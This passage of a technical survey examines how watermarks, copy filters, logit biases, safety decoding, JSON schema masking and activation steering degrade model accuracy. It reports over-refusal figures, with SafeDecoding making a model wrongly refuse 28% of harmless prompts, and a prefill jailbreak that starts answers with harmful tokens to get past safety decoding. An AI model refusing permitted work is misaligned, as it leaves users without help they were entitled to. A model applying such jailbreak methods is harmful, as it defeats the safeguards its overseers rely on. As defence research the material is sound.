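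A second possible cause is how the researchers adjusted watermark strength. Ordinary Gumbel sampling has no strength setting. Its signal depends on text length and the model's uncertainty, and an unmarked perplexity of 1.45 leaves very little uncertainty. By a rough calculation, 90% detection would take about 200 tokens, but the printed answers are much shorter. Raising the temperature would make the watermark easier to detect but would also cause more wrong answers. A SynthID-style scheme can strengthen its signal by using more than two candidates per match, but it then no longer preserves the distribution. The paper doesn't report which settings changed. The loss rose from 0.5% to 4.8%, whereas it would have been close to zero at every detection rate if the guarantee had held.

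The order in which the watermark and the top-p cut-off are applied could also matter. The researchers used a top-p of 0.9. Suppose the right token has a probability of 0.93 and its only rival has 0.07. Without a watermark, the cut-off removes the rival, so the model always picks the right token. If a one-layer tournament watermark acts before the cut-off, the right token's probability falls to 0.865 in a quarter of cases, and the rival survives. The average risk of an error at that position rises from zero to 3.4%. If the watermark acts after the cut-off, the risk stays at zero.

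Two other settings were unsuitable for copying facts. A repetition penalty of 1.1 made tokens less likely once they had appeared, and another rule banned repeating any sequence of three tokens. Hugging Face's software also applies both rules to the prompt by default, but the ban probably didn't cover the prompt here, because the printed unmarked answers copy more than three consecutive tokens from the passage. Even so, such a ban could prevent the model from writing a unit such as "mg/dL" twice. Both rules applied with and without the watermark, but they could have increased the damage from any bias by making the right token less certain.

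The researchers also don't report the unmarked model's accuracy. With MorphMark, another watermark, 43 answers went from wrong to right, so the unmarked model got at least 43 answers wrong. A second unmarked run with a different seed would have shown how many answers change by chance. If the researchers had favoured questions that the unmarked model got right the first time, even that second run would have appeared to lose accuracy.

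Chance alone probably can't explain the losses, although some of the published confidence intervals are too narrow. With Unbiased Watermark, a distribution-preserving scheme, 71 answers got worse and 35 got better. The paper gives an interval of 3.1% to 3.9% for the net loss, but with 1,000 pairs the interval should be about 1.6% to 5.6%, which still excludes zero.

Sander and colleagues, however, found no systematic drop when they ran TextSeal with five keys on five benchmarks. *Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compared watermarks on 1,000 prompts, scoring translations by BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. The unmarked model scored 20.2, SynthID 20.4 and the green list with a delta of 2 17.9. ITS-Edit, which like SynthID should preserve the distribution, scored only 18.0. A translation can also get a high BLEU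 score and still contain a wrong date.

Huang, Luo and colleagues report large factual losses for distribution-preserving schemes, but their comparison has a clear problem. On their larger set of 300 questions, the share of altered or missing facts was 0.28% without a watermark, 12.89% with the plain green list and 14.17% with Unbiased Watermark. But with either watermark, perplexity also fell from 14.85 to about 8, and overlap with the reference answers fell from 54.5% to about 16%. Unbiased Watermark should not change the text that much, so the marked and unmarked runs probably differed in some other way, such as the prompt or the length of the answers.

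*Invisible Ink, Visible Lies* therefore gives good evidence that a strong green-list watermark corrupts facts even when the source is in the prompt, and that an entropy threshold doesn't prevent this. It doesn't settle whether a correctly implemented distribution-preserving watermark does any harm. A better test would keep the temperature fixed, apply the watermark after all other changes to the probabilities, use several keys and include a second unwatermarked run.

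### Watermarked medical text

Medical text has many terms that can't be changed without changing the meaning. Hastuti, Rajagede and colleagues (2025), in *Factuality Beyond Coherence*, tested four watermarks on three tasks: continuing medical passages, answering health questions and summarising patients' questions. The first two tasks had 200 items each, with outputs of about 200 tokens. Most of the results come from Meditron-7B, a model trained further on medical writing. GPT-4o compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers and scored them for coherence, relevance and factual accuracy.

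The table shows results for Meditron-7B. The second and third columns come from health questions, where detectors caught at least 96.5% of each method's watermarked answers. The last column shows how much more often the model named diseases unrelated to those in a human-written reference text.

| Watermark | Drop in factual accuracy score | Perplexity (unmarked: 8.7) | Increase in unrelated diseases |
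|---|---|---|---|
| Plain green list | 4.8% | 11.9 | 3.1% |
| SWEET | 7.5% | 11.2 | 3.2% |
| DiPmark | 8.1% | 9.9 | 0.6% |
| EXP-edit | 16.3% | 24.3 | 1.8% |

DiPmark did worse than the green list on one measure of factual accuracy, the judge's scores, but much better on the other, the count of diseases. The count is crude, because a disease can be relevant to the question without appearing in the reference. EXP-edit's perplexity is also suspicious, since a distribution-preserving watermark should leave perplexity almost unchanged. The marked and unmarked runs may have used different sampling settings.

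Hastuti and colleagues conclude that factual accuracy often suffers more than coherence. Their averages across all tasks and methods don't support this, because coherence fell by 11.58% and factual accuracy by 11.09%. Six people, two of them medical practitioners, also rated about a tenth of the texts. Their factual accuracy ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.61, so GPT-4o was a useful but far from exact judge.

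*Marking the Wrong Symptoms* criticises this study for limiting answers to 25 tokens and for not comparing hallucinations with a paired unmarked baseline. The first objection conflicts with the study itself, in which Hastuti and colleagues describe 200-token texts. The second has some merit because they used the human-written text as their reference, though they did compare hallucination rates between marked and unmarked text.

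*Marking the Wrong Symptoms* has stronger evidence that correct final answers can hide factual errors in the reasoning. Models answered medical examination questions, and another language model checked their reasoning. A physician who reviewed 650 outputs agreed well with the checking model on invented terms, but only moderately on misused ones. The errors included "plutonium channels" for potassium channels and "Pentaprazole" for the drug pantoprazole.

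The researchers set each watermark to the lowest strength that reached 99% detection at a 1% false-positive rate. With the distortionary version of SynthID, the accuracy of Phi-4-14B fell by only 3.2 points, but the share of questions it answered correctly with faulty reasoning rose from 11.4% to 26.3%. With DiPmark under one fixed key, that share rose by a small but statistically significant 3.6 points. SynthID's quality matched the unmarked model's up to 90% detection and declined at higher rates. This fits the idea that the harm comes from settings that no longer preserve the model's output distribution.

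For models that write out their reasoning before answering, watermarking only the final answer avoids much of the damage. When researchers watermarked both the reasoning and the answer with a green list, the reasoning became less efficient and its terminology less precise. At a delta of 5, the output was also 36% to 69% longer. When they watermarked only the answer, quality was about the same as without a watermark. A deployer loses little by leaving hidden reasoning unmarked, since users normally see only the answer. The answer still needs its own check, because an error there, such as a wrong dosage, reaches the user.

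### Verbatim quotation

An exact quotation can't carry a watermark because its tokens are the same whoever writes them. This also applies to Gumbel and tournament sampling, because their detectors score the written tokens.

A stronger watermark only makes an exact copy less likely. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.999, a green-list watermark with a delta of 2 lowers the chance of copying a 100-token clause correctly from about 90% to about 79%.

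A quotation can also cause a false alarm. Under a fixed key, a well-known passage gets nearly the same score every time anyone copies it. At a 1% false-positive rate, about one in a hundred such passages would trigger the detector by chance, and anyone who submitted one alone would be flagged. The detector should exclude text that matches a known source from the score. When a program writes a quotation, it can switch the watermark off or insert the passage directly from the source. Direct insertion is safer because it also prevents the model's ordinary copying errors.

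### Filters against copying

Some filters deliberately prevent exact copying. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Choquette and colleagues, 2022) describes an early one, MemFree decoding. The program keeps a list of forbidden sequences of n tokens. Before it writes a token, it checks whether that token would complete one of them. If so, it tries the model's next choice, and so on until one is allowed. It stores the list in a Bloom filter, a compact structure that never misses a forbidden sequence but occasionally blocks a permitted one.

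A filter that blocks any sequence of n tokens found in a protected text can turn a quotation into a misquotation. When it blocks the right word, the model must use an alternative, even if it gave the right word a probability of 0.99 and every alternative at most 0.01. The sentence may still read well, so the user has no warning that the quotation is wrong. The filter doesn't block quotations shorter than n tokens or close paraphrases of a protected text.

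In *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested MemFree and other methods on news articles and books. They checked whether each method prevented copying and whether the model could still state facts from the protected text, since copyright doesn't cover facts. MemFree and an instruction not to copy both reduced copying but didn't eliminate it. Adding random noise to the logits of the highest-scoring tokens also reduced copying, but the model lost much of its factual knowledge. Watermarks cause similar damage because they also change the logits arbitrarily, which makes the model less likely to write the right name or number.

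Other filters suppress the output. Wei and colleagues quote GitHub's description of a filter in its coding assistant, Copilot. The filter compares a suggestion and its surrounding code, about 150 characters in all, with public code on GitHub, and hides the suggestion if it finds a match or near match. Programmers should copy licence notices exactly, but standard software licences would probably trigger such a filter because the same text appears in a huge number of public projects.

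Google's models can also stop partway through an answer. Google Cloud documentation lists "RECITATION" as a reason for stopping, and explains that the system flagged the response for "unauthorized citations". Developers have reported such blocks during legitimate work:

- **Translation.** Halas, in *FinishReason::RECITATION issue wtih my own content via API*, was translating text from a personal website, and the filter cited that same website as the source.
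- **Transcription.** *Encountering the finishReason* describes blocks on documents that a team had permission to transcribe, even when the team specified a JSON schema for the output.
- **Public documents.** Martin_Phee, in *RECITATION just started out the blue*, was using an older Gemini model to extract text from files on the US Food and Drug Administration's website. It processed 3,000 files one day without trouble and failed on many the next.
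- **Code.** *No response due to RECITATION finishReason* concerns a user who had supplied code for the model to reorganise.

These complaints show that permission to use a text doesn't always prevent a block. They don't measure how often such blocks happen, and Google may have changed the filter since some of them were made. The replies to Halas and Martin_Phee suggest raising the temperature, which is poor advice for exact copying because it makes wrong words more likely.

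A provider could exempt text that appears in the prompt, which would allow translation and transcription. But the prompt may also contain an article that the system retrieved from the web, and Wei and colleagues note that lawsuits already concern this kind of copying. The provider would need to distinguish documents the user supplied from retrieved ones, and even then the user might not own the rights to what they supplied.

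For quotations, a filter that stops the output is safer than one that substitutes words, because the user can see that something is missing. A program that receives the output still has to check the stated reason for stopping, or it may save a partial document as complete. Empty responses can cause problems too. Daniel, a developer working with legal documents, reported that a blocked response lacked the fields his program expected.

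## Logit biases, banned tokens and output schemas

A filter against copying blocks a token only when it would complete a forbidden sequence, while a logit bias applies to a token regardless of context. Output schemas are stricter than either, since they can rule out almost the whole vocabulary at a step. Deployers often combine these controls with a watermark, which causes some of the worst errors.

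### What a bias does to a probability

On some of its models, OpenAI lets developers set a bias between −100 and 100 for any token. A bias of b changes a probability of p to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{b}}{p\,e^{b} + 1 - p}.$$

A logit bias of −1 lowers a token's probability from 0.99 to 0.97, which most users would never notice. A bias of −5 lowers it to 0.40, and −10 to less than 0.005. Under greedy decoding, the outcome also depends on how the remaining 0.01 is divided among the other tokens. If a single token holds all of it, that token's logit is 4.6 below the correct token's, and a bias of −5 puts it ahead. If ten tokens share it equally, each logit is 6.9 below, and the correct token is still chosen.

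Positive biases can do as much harm. A bias of +5 raises a token's probability from 0.0001 to about 0.015. Over 50 positions where the token doesn't belong, it then has a 52% chance of appearing at least once. OpenAI uses +5 in its example to encourage "microwave" in a sentence about reheating soup, and suggests a smaller value if the model repeats the word too often.

### Why bans misfire

A logit bias acts on tokens, so a deployer who wants to ban a word may have to ban several tokens. In OpenAI's example, banning "time" takes two entries, one for the word with a leading space and one without. The word can still appear with different capitalisation or as a sequence of smaller tokens. Banning those smaller tokens would also affect other words that contain them.

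*Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias*, a guide to an early OpenAI model, gives an example of a ban that worked. When asked for the capital of France with penalties on the tokens " Paris" and " par", the model answered that France is a country. The penalties blocked the right answer, so the model gave the next most likely one.

A banned word may be one that a program needs. Suppose a deployer bans "kill" to keep threats out of a chatbot's answers. Python's method for forcibly stopping another process is also named `kill()`. A coding assistant under this ban might write `terminate()` instead, which on Linux sends a request that the other process can ignore. The program would pass most tests and occasionally hang. In a toxicology record, a ban on drug names could put the wrong substance in the field. A ban causes errors like these every time the word is needed, rather than occasionally as a watermark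 does.

A deployer should compare the ban list with the function names, commands and field values that the application uses. For most purposes, checking the finished text for banned words is safer than banning tokens, because the check can use context to distinguish "kill" in a threat from "kill" in a line of Python.

### Safety decoding with a second model

A fixed bias ignores context. Safety decoding works out a new adjustment at each step by comparing the model with a second, safer one. The best-known version comes from Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, who noticed that when a jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat a model's safety training) succeeds, words such as "Sorry" are still among the likeliest first tokens. The method raises their probability:

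1. Before deployment, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on refusals of 36 harmful requests. This copy is the expert.
2. At each step, both models compute their next-token probabilities.
3. The program keeps only tokens that rank high in both models, with a minimum of five.
4. It gives each of these tokens the score p + α(p′ − p), where p is the original model's probability, p′ is the expert's and α is 3. It then rescales the scores.
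5. After two tokens it stops, and the original model writes the rest alone.

On Vicuna, a chatbot with weak safety training, this cut the success rate of one automated attack from 100% to 4%.

The formula can select the wrong token at positions where only one token is correct. Suppose the original model gives the right token a probability of 0.99, the expert gives it 0.82, and a single rival has the remaining probability in both models. The formula scores the right token 0.48 and the rival 0.52, so greedy decoding writes the rival even though both models prefer the right token. Applying the formula at every step would break code wherever the expert was slightly less sure than the original.

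Xu and colleagues also stop after two tokens because continuing would make the model too cautious and slow generation. They rely on an earlier finding that jailbreaks usually work by making the model open with agreement. But the opening doesn't always determine whether the model complies. In 31 of 250 responses, it first refused and then complied. SafeDecoding also can't help when the attacker supplies the opening. In *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) started Llama 2 7B's answers with ten harmful tokens, and the attack succeeded 33% of the time without a defence and 34% with SafeDecoding.

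The paper's own method, SSD, reduced this to 4%. It pairs the large model with a small expert of 1.1 billion parameters and tracks how often the two agree. SSD stays close to the large model while they agree and gives the expert more weight when they diverge. The table shows scores on GSM8K.

| Model | No defence | SafeDecoding | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.9 | 14.6 | 13.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 32.3 | 31.5 | 26.5 |
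| Vicuna 7B | 24.6 | 15.5 | 22.4 |

Wang, Zhu and Cheng conclude that SSD preserves the model's ability, but the 13B model lost 18% of its score. Such a loss is expected when a small model that is bad at mathematics influences a better one throughout the answer. SafeDecoding's loss on Vicuna is more surprising, since a change to two tokens lowered the score by over a third. A different opening may have led the model to skip its working. Wang, Zhu and Cheng also scored the answers oddly, using ROUGE-1, which measures shared words, instead of the usual exact check of the final number.

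Xu and colleagues had found much smaller drops, 1% for Vicuna and 5% for Llama 2, on MT-Bench, a set of chat tasks that a language model grades. Coding and mathematics are two of its eight categories, so the average could hide a large drop in either. Neither paper gives a separate score for code. With SafeDecoding, Llama 2 7B also wrongly refused 28% of harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts, up from 20%. With SSD, the rate was 21%.

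Two papers from 2026 suggest the trade-off persists. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* describes decoding-time safety methods in general as adding computation and often reducing usefulness. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* tested defences that insert safety considerations into a model's written reasoning, and found that they either made the model refuse more harmless requests or had little effect.

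Some newer methods don't alter individual tokens. *TrajGuard* (2026) watches the model's internal state for signs of a jailbreak and interrupts the answer, which shouldn't damage a program unless it raises a false alarm. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) has the model write several complete answers and uses a safety measure to pick one. For a model of 1.5 billion parameters, this cut the success rate of one set of harmful prompts from 13.4% to 2.5%. Accuracy fell from 40.9% to 35.5% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but rose from 20.0% to 36.2% on GSM8K, a math test. The GSM8K gain comes from having several answers to choose from, and picking the one with the best perplexity would have raised accuracy to 47.1%.

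### How masking distorts the choice among valid outputs

Schema-constrained decoding sets the probability of every token the schema forbids to zero, then divides the remaining probabilities by their total so that they add up to 1. At many positions in a JSON record, only one token is allowed, such as the colon after a field name, and the decoder writes it regardless of the model's probabilities.

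A mask blocks tokens that are illegal at the current step, but it doesn't account for how likely the model is to produce the legal continuations of the tokens it allows. Suppose a field accepts only `no_action` and `notify`, and the model's most likely answer without the mask is "not sure". The model gives the token "not" a probability of 0.80 and "no" 0.15. Both are legal, because "not" could begin `notify` and "no" could begin `no_action`. If the program writes "not", the only legal continuation is "ify", so the output is `notify` even though the model gives "ify" a probability of 0.01.

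| Output | No mask | Masked at each step | Model's preference among valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| `no_action` | 15% | 16% | 95% |
| `notify` | 1% | 84% | 5% |
| Anything else | 84% | 0% | 0% |

With the mask, the record is valid but usually wrong, so it passes a format check that would have caught most of the bad outputs without the mask. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives a simpler example with strings of five binary digits, where a string that starts with 0 must continue with zeros. There are 17 valid strings, so a model that gives them all equal probability should write 00000 one time in 17, but under masking it does so half the time.

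Grammar-aligned decoding tries to produce the last column of the table instead. *AdapTrack* (2025) describes the goal as keeping the ratio of probabilities that the model gave to any two valid outputs. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) notes that sampling exactly from this distribution is intractable in general, so practical methods approximate it. When the model usually gets the format right, a simple way to sample exactly is to let it write without a mask, discard invalid outputs and try again. If 90% of attempts are valid, this takes 1.1 attempts on average. In the `notify` example it would take about six, and adding `unsure` to the schema would be a better fix.

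A second distortion occurs when the model's tokens don't match the units of the grammar. A model may have a single token for a quotation mark followed by a colon, but a simple parser that only accepts the two characters separately blocks that token. The model then has to produce the same text as separate tokens, a sequence that was rare in its training. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) finds that this can reduce accuracy significantly and proposes a decoder that accepts such combined tokens.

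### The dispute over JSON and reasoning

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) reported that strict formats can hurt reasoning but sometimes help with classification. Most of the loss disappeared when the model answered in ordinary language and then converted its answer into the required format. Later that year, the software company dottxt replied that the comparison was unfair. The debate since then has been about whether the damage comes from asking for JSON or from enforcing it.

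Lee and colleagues tested six open-weight models on mathematics, science and logic with four formats. Asking for the format cost 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it cost another 1.6. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found nearly the reverse on 200 GSM8K problems:

| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
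| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that enforcing a format can't hurt if the prompt stays the same. Masking divides the probability of each valid answer by the product of the Z values along its path, where Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens at each step. No Z exceeds 1, so masking can't make a correct answer that fits the format less likely. In their tests on up to ten models, enforcing the format and restricting answers to plausible values, such as exactly four letters, consistently beat the same prompt without a mask.

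The proof is right, but under its scoring a correct answer in the wrong format is a failure. Lee and colleagues count it as a success, because they search unparseable text for the answer. This difference in scoring probably explains much of the disagreement. It also means Llama's 25-point drop can't have come from masking answers that were already valid. Either many of Llama's correct answers broke the grammar, for example by putting the working before the opening brace, or the software blocked tokens that the grammar allows. The stricter scoring is the relevant one for a deployer whose program reads the output, because the program can't use an answer it can't parse.

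The proof also doesn't show that a valid output is likely to be right. In the `notify` example, masking raised the chance of the correct value from 15% to 16%, as the proof guarantees, but it also raised the chance of an undetected wrong value from 1% to 84%.

Asking for JSON can still reduce accuracy, depending on the model and the schema. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) tested models on 100 hard mathematics problems, with and without a long schema that asked for known values, an approach, verified steps and an answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% either way, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5% with the schema, largely because it ran out of tokens. Lee and colleagues found no loss for the same Haiku model with a much simpler schema. GPT-4o-mini had Fan's most extreme result, falling from 60% to 10% when it had to answer through a function call and so wrote no working.

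Researchers largely agree that the remedy is to have the model reason first and format afterwards. In Fan's tests, this recovered 80% to 87% of the loss for the two weakest models. In tests by Lee and colleagues, a separate formatting step significantly improved results for 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and significantly worsened them for two.

Enforcing an output format tends to help on tasks that need little reasoning. In *Lot Machine* (2026), which extracted entries from auction catalogues, it slightly improved accuracy for most models, and small local models produced no valid JSON without it. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026), it raised five small models to 100% valid output on 14 tasks. Constrained decoding corrected prices that the models had written as text, but it couldn't make the smallest model issue the second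 of two required function calls. Another model issued both, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." In Verma's test of function calls, a schema raised Qwen3-8B's valid calls from 84.5% to 100%, but its correct calls only from 52.0% to 57.5%.

### When a watermark meets a schema

Where a schema allows only one token, that token has a probability of 1 after masking, and no watermark can change it. The watermark can't corrupt the output there, but the position carries no watermark signal. A detector that doesn't account for the schema still counts the token, which adds noise.

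Watermarks are dangerous in fields with only a few legal values because they can change the answer. Suppose a benefits system has a field for whether an applicant is eligible. The right answer is `true`, and the model assigns probabilities of 0.80 to `true` and 0.20 to `false`. Under a green-list watermark with a delta of 2 and half the vocabulary green, `true` is red and `false` is green for a quarter of keys. With those keys, the probability of `true` falls to 0.35, and greedy decoding writes `false`.

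With a given watermark key, this error would affect every applicant in the same way, because the preceding tokens are always the same (`"eligible":`), as with the fixed labels in the film-review test of Ajith and colleagues. One key in four pushes every applicant toward rejection, and another one in four toward acceptance.

Distribution-preserving watermarks have the same problem. With Gumbel sampling, the repeated context gives `true` and `false` the same two random numbers in every record. These numbers set a cut-off, and the program writes `true` only if the model's probability for it is higher. Over all keys, the cut-off is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so with one key in twenty, the deployer would reject every applicant for whom the model's probability for `true` was below 95%. Turning the watermark off after a repeated context helps only within a single response,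 and each applicant probably gets a separate one.

Entropy gating does not protect this field either. An 80:20 choice has an entropy of 0.50 nats, which is above a threshold of 0.3, so the watermark would stay on.

Bans and safety decoding can also conflict with a schema. If a field accepts `approved` or `rejected` and the ban list contains the token for `rejected`, the program will approve nearly everything. If the only legal token is banned, a bias of −100 has no effect because there is no other token to choose. A ban that sets the probability to exactly zero leaves no token, and the program may crash. A schema can also block refusals. A JSON record has to begin with a brace, so the mask removes "Sorry" however much SafeDecoding raises its probability, and the two tokens that SafeDecoding adjusts may both be punctuation. A schema for an assistant that may need to refuse should include a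 field for refusals.

### The order of operations

The order in which a program applies a bias and a temperature setting can matter more than the size of the bias. For example, suppose a token has a probability of 0.99 and a single rival, the bias is −5 and the temperature is 0.5. If the program adds the bias first, the temperature doubles the bias's effect and the token's probability falls to 0.31. If it applies the temperature first, the probability is 0.985. Aspose's *LogitBias*, the documentation of one commercial text generator, states that the bias comes before any filter. Other software may use a different order, so a bias tuned in one system can behave differently in another.

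The mask has to come before any top-p cut-off. If the model gives 0.95 to an opening "Sure" and 0.02 to the brace that the schema requires, a top-p of 0.9 keeps only "Sure". The mask then blocks it, and nothing is left. A safe order is:

1. Apply the schema's mask and any bans, and stop with an error if no token remains.
2. Apply the temperature.
3. Apply the top-k or top-p cut-off.
4. Apply the watermark, unless the current field is exempt.

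The watermark comes last because a watermark that acts before the cut-off can let wrong tokens back in, as in the earlier examples.

### Exempting field values

A schema makes exemptions easy because the parser tracks which field the model is writing. The program can switch the watermark off for numbers, dates, Booleans, identifiers and fixed lists of values, and leave it on for free text such as a summary or an explanation. It can handle bans in the same way. The deployer has to label the string fields by hand, because some hold names or quoted clauses rather than free text.

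The detector should then parse the record and score only the free-text fields. This removes the noise from forced tokens and keeps detection working if other software reorders the fields or changes the spacing. By the earlier estimate for news prose, reaching an expected z of 4 at a delta of 2 takes about 90 tokens of free text. A record with a 15-token comment is too short to test alone, but six such records together might be enough. A record without free text needs another kind of label, such as a digital signature or a field that names the model.

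### Few tests on structured output

Very little has been published on how watermarks or safety biases affect JSON, tables or tool calls. Gu and colleagues list JSON, SQL and HTML among the low-entropy tasks that are hard to watermark, but the results described earlier concern code. *WorldMark* (2026) notes that existing studies focus on single responses and that watermarks in agents, which act over many steps, remain largely unexplored. The examples above are therefore calculations, and a deployer would have to measure schema validity and field accuracy under several keys.

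Some researchers watermark an agent's decisions instead of its words. *Agent Guide* (2025) has the model assign probabilities to a list of possible behaviours, then biases the choice among them. *AgentMark* (2026) has the agent output a JSON object with a probability and arguments for every available tool. This keeps the watermark out of the JSON syntax, but the watermark can now lead the agent to choose the wrong tool. That may not matter if the choice is between two interchangeable search tools, but a choice between `refund_order` and `cancel_order` usually has one right answer. If the agent gives the right tool a probability of 0.9, even a method that follows the stated probabilities exactly will pick a wrong tool one time in ten, whereas an agent that always took its first choice would pick the right one.

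## Steering a model's activations without losing accuracy

Activation steering can adjust general traits such as honesty or readiness to refuse, which no list of favoured or banned tokens could capture. Its effect on individual logits is hard to predict, so the deployer has to measure the loss of accuracy.

### Building and adding the vector

Each token's activations include a list of numbers called the residual stream, 4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. Every layer takes this list as input and adds its output to it.

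Contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Rimsky and colleagues published in 2024, looks for a direction in these numbers that goes with a behaviour. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested it on four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Building the vector for one behaviour and one layer ℓ takes three steps:

1. Collect questions that each have two opposite answers. For sycophancy, one answer agrees with the user's stated opinion and the other sticks to a contrary judgement.
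2. Run the model on each question twice, once with each answer attached, and record the activations after layer ℓ at the position of the answer.
3. Subtract the activations for the opposed answer (h⁻) from those for the matching answer (h⁺), and average the differences over all N questions.

$$v_{\ell} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{+}_{i,\ell} - h^{-}_{i,\ell}\right)$$

The question is the same in both runs, so most of what it contributes to the activations cancels out. During generation, the program adds the vector to the activations x at the same layer:

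$$x' = x + \alpha v_{\ell}$$

The coefficient α sets the direction and strength of the steering. A positive α makes the behaviour more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and zero leaves the model unchanged. Doubling α doubles the change to the activations at layer ℓ, but not necessarily the change in the text, because the later layers don't respond in proportion.

A value of α means little by itself because steering vectors and activations differ in length between layers and models. Raj therefore also reports η, the length of the added vector as a share of the typical activation length. If α is 1.5 and the steering vector has a length of 4, the added vector has a length of 6, which is 15% of an activation of length 40 but 5% of one of length 120.

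### The same push at every token

Contrastive activation addition (CAA) steers every token the model generates, whether or not the token is relevant to the target behaviour. For example, an honesty vector is applied equally to a sentence in which an assistant admits a mistake and to every bracket, digit and variable name in the code that follows. Some versions also steer the prompt, which changes how the model processes the question.

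To see how this reaches a forced token, imagine adding the vector just before the model computes its logits. Each token in the vocabulary has its own list of weights, w, and its logit is roughly the product of w with the activations. The right token's lead over a rival then changes by

$$\alpha\,(w_{\text{right}} - w_{\text{rival}})\cdot v.$$

The change in the lead is zero only if the vector is perpendicular to the difference between the two lists of weights, and nothing in CAA ensures that for a closing bracket and its rivals. CAA normally adds the vector at an earlier layer, so the later layers transform it first, and the change in the lead also depends on the text so far.

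Suppose the right token has a probability of 0.99 and a single rival has the rest. The right token then leads by ln 99, or about 4.6 logits. If steering reduces that lead by 3 logits, to 1.6, the odds fall to about 4.9 to 1 and the right token's probability falls to 83%. Greedy decoding would still pick it, but random sampling would pick the rival about one time in six. If steering had added 3 logits instead, the probability would have risen only to 99.95%. So even if helpful and harmful shifts of this size were equally common, the right token's average probability would drop to 91.5%.

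A few such positions are enough to ruin a program. If the correct token's lead shrinks by 3 logits at five of 50 forced positions and stays the same at the others, the chance of getting all 50 right falls from 61% to 25%. A green-list watermark with a delta of 2 can reduce a lead by at most 2 logits, whereas steering has no built-in limit.

### Choosing a strength within a capability budget

Raj turned the choice of layer and coefficient into a fixed procedure:

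1. **Choose the layer by its effect on behaviour.** Scan every layer with α at 1 and −1, then try coefficients from −2 to 2, in steps of 0.5, on the nine layers around the best one. Keep the layer with the largest combined effect in the two directions.
2. **Set a capability budget** of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points.
3. **Test each coefficient** on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, with 1,400 to 1,500 questions from each, and compare it with the unsteered model on the same questions. The whole confidence interval for the loss has to lie within the budget on all three.
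4. **Pick the coefficient** with the strongest effect on behaviour among those that pass. If none passes, leave the model unsteered.
5. **Freeze the layer and the coefficient**, and retest both behaviour and capability on new questions. If the setting fails, there is no second choice.

The retest is needed because some settings pass step 3 by luck, and step 4 favours strong settings that only just passed. The seven behaviours included sycophancy, refusal, hallucination (making things up) and acceptance of being corrected or shut down. Four models and two directions bring the total to 56 cases for each budget.

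| Budget | Cases where some steering passed selection | Of these, survived the retest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

Averaged over all the selected settings, steering changed the probability of the matching answer by 12.5 percentage points during selection and 12.4 in the retest. Settings that failed the retest did so mostly because they reduced capability too much. At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 settings still changed behaviour in the intended direction, but only nine stayed within the budget.

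Some of those failures are probably noise, as Raj acknowledges. Suppose a harmless vector changes the outcome of 4% of 1,500 questions, half for the better and half for the worse. The 95% interval for the loss then extends about 1 point on either side of the estimate, so the vector fails a 1-point budget about half the time on each benchmark. A deployer who wants a budget this tight needs several times as many questions.

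Noise of this size matters less with a 3-point budget, but more than a quarter of the settings still failed. The number that survived also varied by model, from 8 of 14 settings for Mistral 7B to 12 of 14 for Qwen2.5 7B. A deployer therefore can't assume that a coefficient from a paper, or from a single round of tuning, will stay within the budget.

### Losses outside the budget

A capability budget limits losses only on the tests it includes. Raj tested the settings chosen under the 3-point budget on GSM8K, which was not used to select them. Accuracy fell by 10.24 percentage points on average. Only 14 of the 56 settings showed a clear fall individually, but with 64 problems, a 10-point loss is only six or seven problems, which is hard to distinguish from chance variation. The average is better evidence, although every setting was tested on the same 64 problems.

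The budget probably missed this because all three of its tests are multiple-choice. The DenMark watermark also lowered accuracy on GSM8K but hardly lowered it on multiple-choice tests. In a written solution, each token is another chance to go wrong. If a solution has 150 tokens that must be right, raising the risk of a fatal error by less than 0.1 percentage points per token is enough to lower accuracy from 80% to 70%. A test that scores only one token would not detect such a change. Code and long quotations also need many tokens to be right, so a deployer who serves them should include tests of them in the budget.

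Perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, rose by only 6.63% on average, which was little indication of the drop in accuracy on GSM8K. Both effects tended to grow with η, with a rank correlation of 0.82 for the rise in perplexity (on a log scale) and 0.57 for the drop in GSM8K accuracy.

Raj also had the models answer 24 open questions for each of three behaviours, and a language model scored the behaviour from 0 to 4.

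| Behaviour | Steered away from it | Unsteered | Steered toward it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Sycophancy was the only behavior that steering both increased and decreased as intended. Steering away from hallucination seems to have made the models hallucinate slightly more, even though those vectors had passed selection on two-choice questions.

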